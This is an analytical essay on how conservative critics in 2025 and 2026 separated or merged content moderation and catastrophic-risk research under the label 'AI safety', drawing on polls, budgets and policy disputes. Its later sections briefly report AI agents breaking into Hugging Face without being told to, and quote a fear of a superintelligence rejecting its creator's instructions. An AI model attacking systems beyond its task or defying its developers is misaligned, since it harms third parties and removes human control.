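Most of the prominent conservative critics of 2025 and 2026 could tell content moderation from catastrophic-risk research, and they disagreed mainly about how one leads to the other. Marc Andreessen had said in December 2022 that the people who write rules about slurs and the people who fear a runaway AI belong to one project.

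A reader can test whether an argument depends on merging the two meanings by taking a text that mentions both, replacing each "AI safety" with "content moderation" or "catastrophic-risk research", and seeing whether the argument still holds. A complaint that chatbots avoid certain opinions still holds, but a conclusion that nobody is really working on the risk of runaway AI usually does not, because the evidence for it came from chatbots' opinions.

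The critics take five positions, but this classification rests on only about twenty texts, many of them short news reports. Most of the evidence comes from one newsletter, one podcast host, one former official and one magazine, so it cannot show how many conservatives hold each view. A study of broadcasts would be a better guide. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) examined how Fox News covers AI risk, because the network is the largest right-wing outlet and helps form opinion on government policy.

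The split was visible early in Trump's second term. In *Does Humanity Have a Future in the Virtual and AI Age?*, Douthat compared his interviews with Andreessen and with Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*. Both men opposed "woke" politics, but Douthat thought this hid a deep disagreement. Andreessen wanted Silicon Valley free of progressive ideology and regulation, while Bannon feared that an unregulated Silicon Valley would make ordinary people obsolete.

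### "Safety" as one censorship project

The conservative newsletter The Dossier comes closest to Andreessen's old claim. Its early 2026 article *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* starts with Dario Amodei and his colleagues leaving OpenAI over safety and founding Anthropic. The writer says nobody can measure Anthropic's guardrails against AGI, but anyone can see its chatbot resist questions about climate policy, transgender issues or voter identification. He infers that the guardrails exist to enforce progressive opinions. His favourite evidence is a question about whether one should "misgender" the former athlete Caitlyn Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a later version of one that Aaron Sibarium put to ChatGPT in 2023.

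He is partly right about measurement. No company has shown how much its safeguards reduce the chance of losing control of a future system. But a year earlier, Anthropic had published figures on how well its classifiers stop people from getting help with chemical weapons, and those classifiers do not screen for opinions. If the two subjects had separate names, the complaint about political bias could still be true, but the claim that the work "isn't about preventing Skynet" would need its own evidence.

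The article also contains an argument that works only if the two groups are different. The writer describes a "doomer faction" that wants to stop AI research altogether. He thinks its extreme demands help the censors by making heavy moderation look like a reasonable compromise. He concedes that some people in the field sincerely want protection against superintelligence, but calls that scenario "largely a distraction".

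Another article in The Dossier, written ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, never mentions catastrophe. It is about Guardrails Alliance, a political group that had raised $11.7 million. The group's executive director, Shaunna Thomas, complained in November 2025 that rich men had dismantled trust and safety teams, and she called for government regulation. The writer concludes that "AI-safety" groups want to restore the moderation of the pandemic years, when Twitter removed posts that contradicted health authorities.

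This is better evidence than the Jenner question, because Thomas does seem to want stronger moderation as well as AI regulation. It is weak evidence about the other groups. The same article cites an Axios report that AI-safety groups had spent $48 million across Democratic and Republican races, which would be unusual if they were an arm of the Democratic Party. The writer also accepts preventing fraud and unlawful discrimination as proper aims, so he approves of some bias mitigation.

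A third article in The Dossier, from about September 2026, is more careful. The writer calls "safety" an "exceptionally elastic label" that can cover preventing clear harms or deciding which opinions a model may express. He divides the doomers into true believers and corporate ones such as Amodei, and thinks most of them are sincere. He objects that both camps want a small circle of approved people to supervise AI, and that this circle could then control speech. His objection would still apply if the two meanings of "safety" had separate names, because it concerns who would hold power under either kind of rule.

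### Populists who fear the machines

Bannon fears advanced AI and describes the danger in stronger terms than most researchers do. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quotes him on *War Room* calling AI the most radical transformation in human history and saying of its development, "It must be stopped." He accused the companies' leaders of seeking money, power and eternal life. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute petition to ban research that could lead to superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

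Bannon's programme had long attacked "woke liberals", as Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* observes, and AI became another target. His case against AI does not depend on his case against liberals. Even if every chatbot were politically neutral, he would still object that a few executives were building something they might not control.

Bannon's reasons for this view differed from Yudkowsky's. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, an interview from shortly after a conservative conference in December 2025, he called AI "the central issue of our time" and spoke of summoning a demon, a phrase Elon Musk had used in 2014. But he said the basic question was whether "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. He was mostly concerned with who will control AI, whereas alignment researchers ask whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

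In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a Washington event with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that both warned of potentially catastrophic risks, but Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon wanted an executive order because he thought legislation would take too long. Sanders also asked for an immediate pause. Bannon told NPR, in *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), that he wanted regulation without halting American development, perhaps through a body like the Atomic Energy Commission. He also wanted to cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies.

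That position is hard to reconcile with the petition he had signed, unless he would ban only research aimed at superintelligence. His plan for China could also slow American work. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study that found 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2019 were still there years later.

Like Bannon, more than 60 Trump allies urged the president in 2026 to require testing and approval of powerful models before release, according to The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism*. On 21 May, Trump instead called off a planned order on voluntary access to new models because he did not want to weaken America's lead, but he signed a version in June. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, places the broadcaster Tucker Carlson with Bannon on the "populist right" and lists jobs, corporate power, child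 safety and religious values among that group's concerns.

Some people who fear extinction from AI had approached conservatives directly. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who posts on LessWrong, spoke about AI risk at the National Conservatism Conference and argued that stopping reckless development should not be a partisan matter. He also distrusted much technical safety research, which he thought companies used to look responsible while they pressed ahead. Conservatives could therefore hear "AI safety" attacked as a cover for building dangerous machines as well as for censorship.

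### David Sacks: two risks, one of them exaggerated

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026, separated the two meanings more clearly than anyone else in the administration, but rejected the policies proposed for both kinds of risk. On a podcast in May 2025, he called mass unemployment and superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about" but said people were hyping them without evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He suspected that Anthropic had an agenda.

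He made the full argument that autumn on the podcast of Andreessen's investment firm (machine transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025*, 2026). He said the biggest risk of AI was George Orwell's *1984*, "not the Terminator". People would soon get most of their information through AI, he argued, and those in power could use it to rewrite history, censor opinions and watch everyone. He expected the trust and safety apparatus built for social media to move into AI.

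Sacks traced the danger to state laws against "algorithmic discrimination". Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise applicants' debts. The summaries are accurate, but the bank turns down more people who speak little English, a protected group in Colorado. As Sacks describes such laws, the model's developer could be liable as well as the bank. He thought developers could protect themselves only by adding a "DEI layer" that withholds or distorts true answers.

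The link between bank loans and rewritten history is weak. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025), a conservative essay that also criticizes the Colorado law, says the law requires companies to assess the impact of algorithms they use in significant hiring and advertising decisions. A chatbot's picture of the founding fathers is not that kind of decision. Sacks also attributed Gemini's black George Washington to the Biden administration's attempt to promote diversity through its AI order. But the order's equity provisions set no rules for chatbots' answers about history, and OpenAI had made a similar adjustment to DALL·E 2 more than a year before Biden signed the order.

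Sacks gave separate reasons for doubting the risk of losing control of AI. He said an AI system does not come up with its own objective, so people have to tell it what to do, check the result and usually ask again. He saw five companies overtaking one another, with no model pulling ahead by improving itself. He also doubted forecasts of automated AI researchers, because setting research goals might already require AGI.

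These arguments are about machines and do not depend on whether chatbots are "woke". Sacks saw a political link between runaway AI and censorship. He believed that frightening people about runaway AI would lead them to accept rules requiring government approval of models, and that these rules would give officials the power to control information. His worry about censorship therefore explains his hostility to catastrophic-risk policy, but he still treated the two as separate issues.

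Sacks's evidence that companies were frightening people on purpose was mixed. Jack Clark of Anthropic had compared AI to the shapes a child fears in a dark room, except that when the light goes on the monsters are really there. Sacks took this as an admission that the fear was invented, although Clark plainly meant that the danger was real. Sacks also cited a lawyer's report that Clark, answering questions, had said that transparency laws were a step towards government approval of models and that fear was part of the strategy. This second-hand account, if accurate, supports the charge that Anthropic wanted stricter rules than it was then asking for.

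Reports of Sacks's views often covered only one of the two meanings. DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, in the conservative Western Journal, reported that Sacks found the term "woke AI" too trivial and preferred "Orwellian AI". In November, Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2025) covered his attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires whom he blamed for public distrust of AI.

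By August 2026 Sacks was mocking Amodei's proposal for a federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China overtook the United States, and that large companies would learn to work the system better than small ones. He made the same objection to aviation and drug regulators, which take years to approve new products. The objection applies to prior approval under either meaning of "safety", whether officials test models for pathogen risks or for bias.

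### Libertarians and concentrated control

In "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe", published on 22 September 2026 in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti uses "AI safety" to mean the movement that fears superintelligence. He thinks its members want to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and would need tyrannical methods to do it. He also thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself.

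Petti's best evidence comes from the movement's own writing. *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several people in the field, includes a hopeful one in which the American government merges the AI companies under presidential control, and a world government run by a benevolent AI eventually follows. Petti finds this one dystopian too, and many readers who share its writers' fears might agree with him.

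His case depends on doubting four assumptions: that AI could outperform people at all kinds of tasks, that it could rapidly improve itself, that a very intelligent system could keep pursuing a destructive goal, and that intelligence would be enough to overcome human will and institutions. If all four are true, wide access to the most capable models is far more dangerous than he allows. Even if they are false, he has to address misuse. Open research helps defenders find flaws in software, but it could also help someone make a pathogen, and a software update can't fix the harm from an epidemic.

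This argument doesn't depend on chatbots' opinions, so giving the two meanings separate names wouldn't change it. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* makes a similar argument about business. It describes how large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, which helped them export and burdened smaller rivals, and predicts that AI rules will also protect the biggest companies. Bannon also suspects the companies of wanting a "moat" against competitors, but he concludes that the regulator should be stronger.

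### A conservative essay that names the difference

The essay in American Affairs, a conservative policy journal, explicitly separates "existential risk", "equity risk" and "employment risk". Equity risk is the concern of people who want algorithms to show no bias against marginalised groups. The essayist finds these people the most off-putting, citing Gemini's images of black female popes. He is more respectful of existential risk, on which he says experts are divided, but he thinks abstract warnings seldom move politicians, and after the pandemic many Americans heard them as another cry of "wolf".

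His objection to existential-risk policy is about persuasion and timing, and he does not accuse its supporters of censorship. He wants lawmakers to begin with harms they can already observe, and hopes this will prepare them for larger ones. Stephen Casper made much the same argument in 2022 from inside the AI safety field.

Conservative think tanks have questioned leaving AI to the market on other grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), an essay in a debate series for such think tanks, appeals to the nuclear family, working-class wages and national security. Of these, only national security overlaps much with catastrophic risk.

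People who separate the two meanings can still be labelled woke. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, opposed nearly all AI regulation but co-wrote a newspaper article in favour of guardrails against catastrophic risk, the AI safety subject furthest from progressive politics. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, former allies denounced him as another woke "safetyist".

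| Critic | Rules on what chatbots say | Loss of control | Preferred policy | Does the argument survive separate names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dossier, early 2026 | Political censorship | Largely a distraction | Hold the "AI safety" movement to account | Only the complaint about censorship |
| Bannon | Not needed for his case | A central danger | A regulator, and no American technology for China | Yes |
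| Sacks, 2025 | The road to "Orwellian AI" | Legitimate worry, but exaggerated | No government approval of models | Yes |
| Reason | Not needed for the case | Rests on doubtful assumptions | Open research | Yes |
| American Affairs | Rules on bias are alarming | Too abstract to move lawmakers | Design standards, starting with children | Yes |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning that its products might endanger the government customers who use them. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a company that might withdraw its product because of the company's views on AI safety. Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models once the government has deployed them in classified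 settings.

The dispute was about contract terms and who has final authority over military technology. Anthropic was trying to limit what the state could do to the public and to its enemies. Neither use at issue has anything to do with offensive language or political balance. The dispute does not fit loss of control neatly either, since an autonomous weapon could do exactly what its commanders intended.

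An official who calls such a company "woke" is therefore referring to restrictions on the military, not to the chatbot's politics. Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" already dealt with political content separately, and it allowed exceptions for national security systems. Texas Public Radio quotes a Defense Department post from September 2026 that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". The post referred to a movement that opponents associate with fear of extinction, and did not mention censorship.

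Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance was also one way to prevent something the administration itself feared. In 2025 Sacks had warned that an AI assistant that knows everything about its user would be a perfect tool for a government that wanted to monitor people. A reader of the first Dossier article made a similar point, commenting that Anthropic wanted only minimal safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, so perhaps the problem was with people rather than AI.

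The Pentagon's position is still partly reasonable, since few people would want a private company to be able to disable a weapon in the middle of a war. The American Conservative concludes that suppliers should have no veto over the state, but that the state should not use its purchasing power to erase ethical limits. The government weakened its own case that Anthropic was too risky to depend on by exploring the use of the company's Mythos model against cyberattacks while it defended the designation.

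### Stricter rules for children

Many conservatives who resent a chatbot's refusals also want limits on what it tells children. *The right's looming war over AI*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, presents AI's effects on society and children as a point of conflict within the right. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, which is hostile to Trump's AI policy, notes that he too had made some gestures towards child safety by March 2026.

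An essay in American Affairs gives the fullest reasons. The essayist proposes replacing the risks that dominated the Biden years with four others: risks to education, knowledge, emotions and ethics. Students hand in chatbot-written essays. Chatbots invent facts and agree with their users. Lonely people treat them as friends or lovers, and the essayist cites a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The essayist asks who is responsible in such a case, the programmer, the investor, the user or nobody.

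He attributes most of these harms to how chatbots present themselves. They flatter users, remember them, sound human and can keep talking indefinitely, and companies could change this without making them less capable. He would keep AI from children, as adults do with other powerful technologies, at least until it meets design standards that prevent it from exploiting children's feelings.

This explains why he sees no contradiction with opposing "woke AI". Society already limits what children may buy and watch, and such rules do not set which political opinions are acceptable for adults. The harm is also visible now, so his complaint that existential risk is too abstract does not apply. Yet a rule against a chatbot playing a child's girlfriend also restricts what the chatbot may say, and enforcing it requires the same training, classifiers and account rules that critics call censorship when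 the subject is politics.

Stricter chatbot rules for children also burden adults. A company can apply them only if it knows which users are children, so adults may have to prove their age. A classifier that detects emotional dependence or talk of suicide will sometimes block a novelist or a grieving parent. China's rules on human-like chatbots also address emotional dependence, and they are overseen by a regulator that also forbids subversion. Andreessen warned about this combination when he predicted that narrow rules would grow. Conservatives who accept that prediction for political speech need a reason to reject it for child protection.

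### After the break-ins

The agent break-ins of summer 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, gave critics a chance to reconsider, since the incidents involved no offensive speech. The break-ins also bear directly on Sacks's claim that AI needs people to tell it what to do, because nobody told the agents to attack another company.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reproduces a post of 13 September in which Sacks cited the Hugging Face episode and told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they did not need Washington's permission. He did not accuse anyone of censorship. Amodei had just called for slower development, after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

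The next day Sacks told CBS News that a company that can't control its technology should not build it. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him as saying that Amodei should explain how to make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead. In this exchange "safe" means under control. Sacks accepted that control might fail and treated that risk as the companies' responsibility.

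That is a fair demand, but it leaves out Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. It also conflicts with his other argument in the same interview, that China would race ahead if American companies paused. That is a reason for each company to carry on even when it has doubts. A company that slowed down alone would also lose ground to American rivals.

David Sacks remained suspicious of motives. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he called the mood "a panic", and Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported his suggestion that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Malone News points out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. That shows Coxon had spoken to the newspaper beforehand, as people who want attention for a warning often do, but it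 is poor evidence about whether he believed the warning.

The other critics changed less. The Dossier did not mention the break-ins when it published its remark about an elastic label, or in its article on the midterms. Bannon had already been demanding a halt or controls for more than a year. Petti argued that belief in superintelligence leads companies to design AI in ways that make it harder to control, but he still wanted research to stay open.

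Sacks later described a fear much closer to the researchers' own, loss of control, without using the word "woke". In a clip that circulated on 1 December 2026, which Freedom Bunker quotes without saying when he spoke, he said his "biggest worry" was a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species with moral status, free to reject its creator's instructions. He compared it to Frankenstein. In 2025 his main fear had been Orwellian AI. Sacks blamed Anthropic's teaching, whereas alignment researchers worry that a system may resist people whatever its makers teach it about itself.

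## What the confusion cost

The shared name may have done less damage than people feared, since most prominent conservative critics could tell the two kinds of work apart. People who blame the name say it misled the public, turned conservatives against catastrophic-risk research, weakened government institutes and drew researchers away from the more serious problems. A proper test of these claims would compare events with a world in which the two subjects had separate names. Without that comparison, it helps to ask who was confused, what they did because of it, and whether they had other reasons to do the same thing.

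### What the public understands

Someone who knows "AI safety" only from chatbots politely refusing requests may conclude that it is about manners, and ignore warnings of catastrophe. To test this, a pollster would have to ask people what the term means. Three sets of pollsters each chose a different meaning in advance instead of asking.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, used "safety" to mean content moderation. In March 2024 they surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans through online panels, with quotas for age, sex, and politics (United States) or region (Germany). Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important four features were when they chose an AI service. The safety feature consisted of measures that prevent the AI from "generating or promoting illegal, dangerous, or harmful content".

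| Feature | Average rating, US | Average rating, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety, meaning no illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Bias mitigation | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| An "aspirational view of society" | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated safety 0.11 points above bias mitigation, a tiny gap given that answers to each question had a standard deviation of more than 1.6 points. The gap among Germans was 0.54 points. In both countries, liberals cared more than conservatives about safety and bias mitigation, and women rated safety about half a point higher than men did. People who strongly supported free speech also rated safety slightly higher, although earlier research on social networks had often found such people more hostile to moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that respondents may not regard a machine's output as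 speech, which would weaken Andreessen's equation of AI safety with censorship.

The American fieldwork ran from 1 to 6 March, within two weeks of Google stopping Gemini from generating images of people. An average rating of 5.54 would be surprising if Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers had discredited bias mitigation with the public. But respondents could call a feature important without giving anything up, so the ratings probably overstate how much they value all four features.

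Jungherr and Rauchfleisch count instructions for weapons and pathogens as harmful content, so their safety question covers insults and part of catastrophic risk, but not loss of control. Public First, a British polling firm, by contrast asked about superintelligence under the heading of AI safety ahead of the Bletchley summit. It found that 48% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. Before the same summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned an "International AI safety survey" in nine countries. Its headline result was widespread support for independent testing of powerful AI.

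A politician could cite any of these surveys as proof that the public wants AI safety. The respondents were less likely to be confused, because each question described its subject.

People may keep the two subjects apart when they answer in their own words. YouGov had an AI program interview people in Britain and sorted their answers into 14 themes, with separate ones for "Information reliability and bias", "AI misuse and online harms" and "Safety and catastrophic risk". The American version produced a similar list, though YouGov warns that its volunteers there did not represent the country. YouGov also says its software found the American themes, so the software may have separated the subjects, rather than the people interviewed.

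There is better evidence that the word "AI" misleads pollsters. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, at 42% to 41%, while Pew found 50% concerned about AI and only 10% excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated one of the polls and reports that the answers depend on what people think "AI" means. The two questions also differ, since one is about costs and benefits and the other is about feelings. Still, if the ambiguity of "AI" can affect poll results this much, the ambiguity of "AI safety" could easily do the same.

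People rank catastrophic risk low even when someone explains it plainly, which is the main reason to doubt that the label hid the risk from the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group and jobs and children were the strongest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, had also found existential risk at the bottom of the public's list of concerns. These findings are compatible with Public First's 48%, because people can agree that extinction deserves attention and still worry more about their jobs, whatever the research is called.

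### Standing with conservatives

Researchers predicted a conservative backlash well before anyone had measured one. Warnings about users' anger at chatbots appeared in 2022, and in late 2024 staff at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, wrote that the right was in danger of dismissing all safety work as "woke AI" posturing. Their post, *Making a conservative case for alignment*, cites a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures that five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. They suspected the letter would have had bipartisan support six to eight months earlier. A later post, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, claims that the officials who mattered had already decided either that they had solved alignment or that "AI safety is about wokeness". Vance's speech in Paris doesn't fit that claim well, because he treated AI safety and censorship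 as separate issues.

Polls of voters show little sign of the predicted backlash. In the annual Harris poll of company reputations that Axios (2026) published in May, Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. If refusals and one-sided poems had turned conservatives against the companies that made chatbots, OpenAI should have suffered most. However, the gap may have grown mainly because Democrats came to think less of the company, and reputation scores don't directly measure views of safety research.

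People who trust AI companies may still support regulating them. In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. Voters also agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Andreessen. The institute's report, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls accelerationism a political loser for Republicans, so the institute was not a neutral pollster. But the result is consistent with *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries. It found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference to that support.

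Message tests suggest an obstacle other than confusion. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

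Conservatives had thought the danger implausible, and a real case helped persuade them. Nothing in the results suggests that they had mistaken the danger for a dispute about slurs or diversity. They backed specific measures, such as mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", more readily than "more regulation", and in the first round people supported the measures whether or not they feared catastrophe. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the change. Engagious also describes the opposing script it tested as full of weak arguments.

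AE Studio tried to persuade Republicans in person, with no comparison group. Its staff met members of the House of Representatives' AI task force, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. They explained how little anyone knows about how AI models work internally, then gave examples of weak security at AI laboratories and Chinese theft of technology. The staff write that once people had absorbed this, those people began to propose remedies themselves, including more money for the American AI Safety Institute. Appeals to national strength worked well, as did proposals for a large public research effort modeled on the Manhattan Project.

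These impressions come from people with a financial interest. AE Studio was asking Congress to fund neglected approaches to alignment, and its staff acknowledge in a footnote that the company does this work. But they also offer a good rival explanation for the field's weak standing on the right. More than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers they had surveyed did not call themselves conservative. Such a group would have trouble persuading Republicans whatever the field was called, and the staff advise finding real conservatives to make the case because pretending doesn't work.

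Some opponents also knew whom they were attacking. Miller, who had spoken about AI risk to national conservatives, describes a campaign by Trump, Sacks and the Department of War against effective altruism. He says the campaign's supporters called fear of catastrophic AI a hoax and a Chinese influence operation. A clearer name for catastrophic-risk research would have given these opponents an easier target.

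Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent safety experts mainly complained about "overly theoretical argumentation" and their community "being too insular". It also notes that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that investors and AI executives support, had reported raising more than $75 million.

Krueger, who accuses the Trump administration of exploiting the label, admits in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* he is unsure how well this worked. His doubt seems right. The attacks clearly influenced officials' choice of words, but the polls and dial tests give little reason to think they changed many voters' minds.

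An experiment could narrow the uncertainty at little expense. A pollster would describe one policy, such as testing new models for help with pathogens, and call it "AI safety" for one random group of conservatives and "AI security" for another. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. If the old name lost more support than that among conservatives, the experiment would probably detect it.

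### Budgets, mandates and a repealed rule

The American figures don't support the idea that a tainted name costs a government institute money. The government technology news site FedScoop reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, partway through that period. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

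Both sums are small for the job. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. A House bill, which the science committee approved unanimously, would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Congress was just as reluctant to fund the centre when it was called the AI Safety Institute, so the change can't have caused the shortage of money.

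Britain's figures are harder to interpret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says it allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26, the first full financial year under the new name, and plans £60 million a year for the following four years. That is a 9% cut before inflation, but it starts more than a year after the renaming, and judging whether the name made any difference would require a budget from before February 2025. The number of staff who changed subject would be a better measure of the new mandate's effect, but it can't be determined from budgets.

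Bias researchers lost the most. Officials dropped discrimination from the American research agreement and bias from the British institute's remit. They kept the weapons tests, though people in 2024 had expected a dispute over bias to put them at risk.

Confusion over the word "safety" is a poor explanation for this loss, because it would not account for Trump's Action Plan also targeting references to climate change. His advisers were removing subjects they disliked. The institutes' budgets do not show how much grant money or how many jobs bias researchers lost.

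The most serious harm the confusion may have caused is Trump's repeal of Biden's order. The repeal ended the reporting rules for the largest models, and nothing comparable replaced them until Trump's order of June 2026, about seventeen months later. Because Biden's order put equity provisions and weapons rules under a single title, Republicans could attack them together. But they also objected that the order hindered innovation, which is unrelated to bias. A separate order on weapons might have survived, or Trump might have repealed it the same day as a burden on business. His 2026 order, which is narrower and rests on national security, is slight evidence that it would have survived. But that order came after another year and a half of progress in AI, which may have persuaded Trump more than any choice of words.

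### Money, talent and measurement

The shared name could also misdirect effort and money. A company that has promised to invest in safety could keep the promise by hiring moderators. A student who wants to prevent a catastrophe could join a "safety" team and spend three years training chatbots to refuse requests. A donor could fund a different kind of work than they intended without noticing.

Much of the donors' money seems to have gone where they intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. It says this spending produced a supply of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Donors who specifically ask for work on existential risk are unlikely to fund content moderation by mistake. Their success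 also makes it hard to argue that the broad meaning of "AI safety" deprived the field of resources.

Diversion is more likely within companies, but outsiders can't easily trace it there because the same engineers may train a classifier on insults one month and on nerve agents the next. To show diversion, someone would have to follow particular grants or careers over time. Roytburg and Miller counted nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, but those counts measure the size of each field, not movement between them.

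The evidence that the confusion harmed measurement is much stronger, since a model's "safety" score could rise while the model became more useful to an attacker. More careful scoring would prevent most of this, but a vague label makes a careless score easier to publicise.

### What the wide term gained

The broad name probably helped make concern about extinction respectable, as Krueger claims, and by 2023 governments were taking an interest. But ChatGPT would have made officials nervous about AI whatever the field was called.

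The word "safety" also appeals to the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up sets of rules whose features vary at random, so that the effect of each feature can be measured. Respondents preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation by 12 percentage points. That effect was about four times as large as the effect of whether the rules came from governments or private bodies, or whether they were national or international. The preference held regardless of what AI was being used for.

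Part of this appeal probably comes from the term's vagueness. A parent may think of children using chatbots, while an engineer may think of runaway systems, and both will choose safety over innovation. A politician can build a majority from such voters, but that majority may split when the law has to specify which harms it covers. Similarly, countries with very different ideas of safety signed the same declaration at Bletchley.

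Transformer argues that a broad coalition doesn't need a broad term. People who feared extinction used to worry that everyday concerns would crowd out their subject and perhaps push it out of legislation. But many more people are angry about jobs, surveillance and the power of AI companies than would march against superintelligence. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that people who feel these pressures now may still "believe in Skynet". The best script that Engagious tested won support by connecting these concerns without presenting them as one problem. It began with jobs and harm to children, went on to Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe.

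### Sorting the costs

In the table, "documented" means a text or measurement shows both the harm and its link to the name. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits the events, but another explanation fits about as well. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing or suggests the opposite.

| Alleged cost | Verdict | What would settle it or show its size |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" scores mix different risks or reward general ability | Documented | A count of the buyers and officials who relied on such scores |
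| Officials cite censorship when they rename bodies that test for weapons | Documented, with little effect on the tests | Staff numbers for each subject before and after |
| The United States lost its reporting rules for about seventeen months | Plausible | Records of whether Trump's advisers considered keeping them |
| Refusals led the public to overlook catastrophic risk | Plausible, but people rank the risk low anyway | A survey that asks what "AI safety" means |
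| Some conservative officials and writers dismissed catastrophic risk as "woke" | Plausible | Accounts from people who changed their minds |
| Conservative voters turned against catastrophic-risk research | Unsupported | An experiment that varies only the label |
| Institutes lost money because of the word "safety" | Unsupported, and American funding stayed level | British budgets from before 2025 |
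| Bias research lost its official place because people confused it with something else | The loss is documented, but confusion as its cause is unsupported | Evidence that officials misunderstood the work they cut |
| Money and talent moved from one kind of work to the other | Unsupported | Grants and careers followed over several years |
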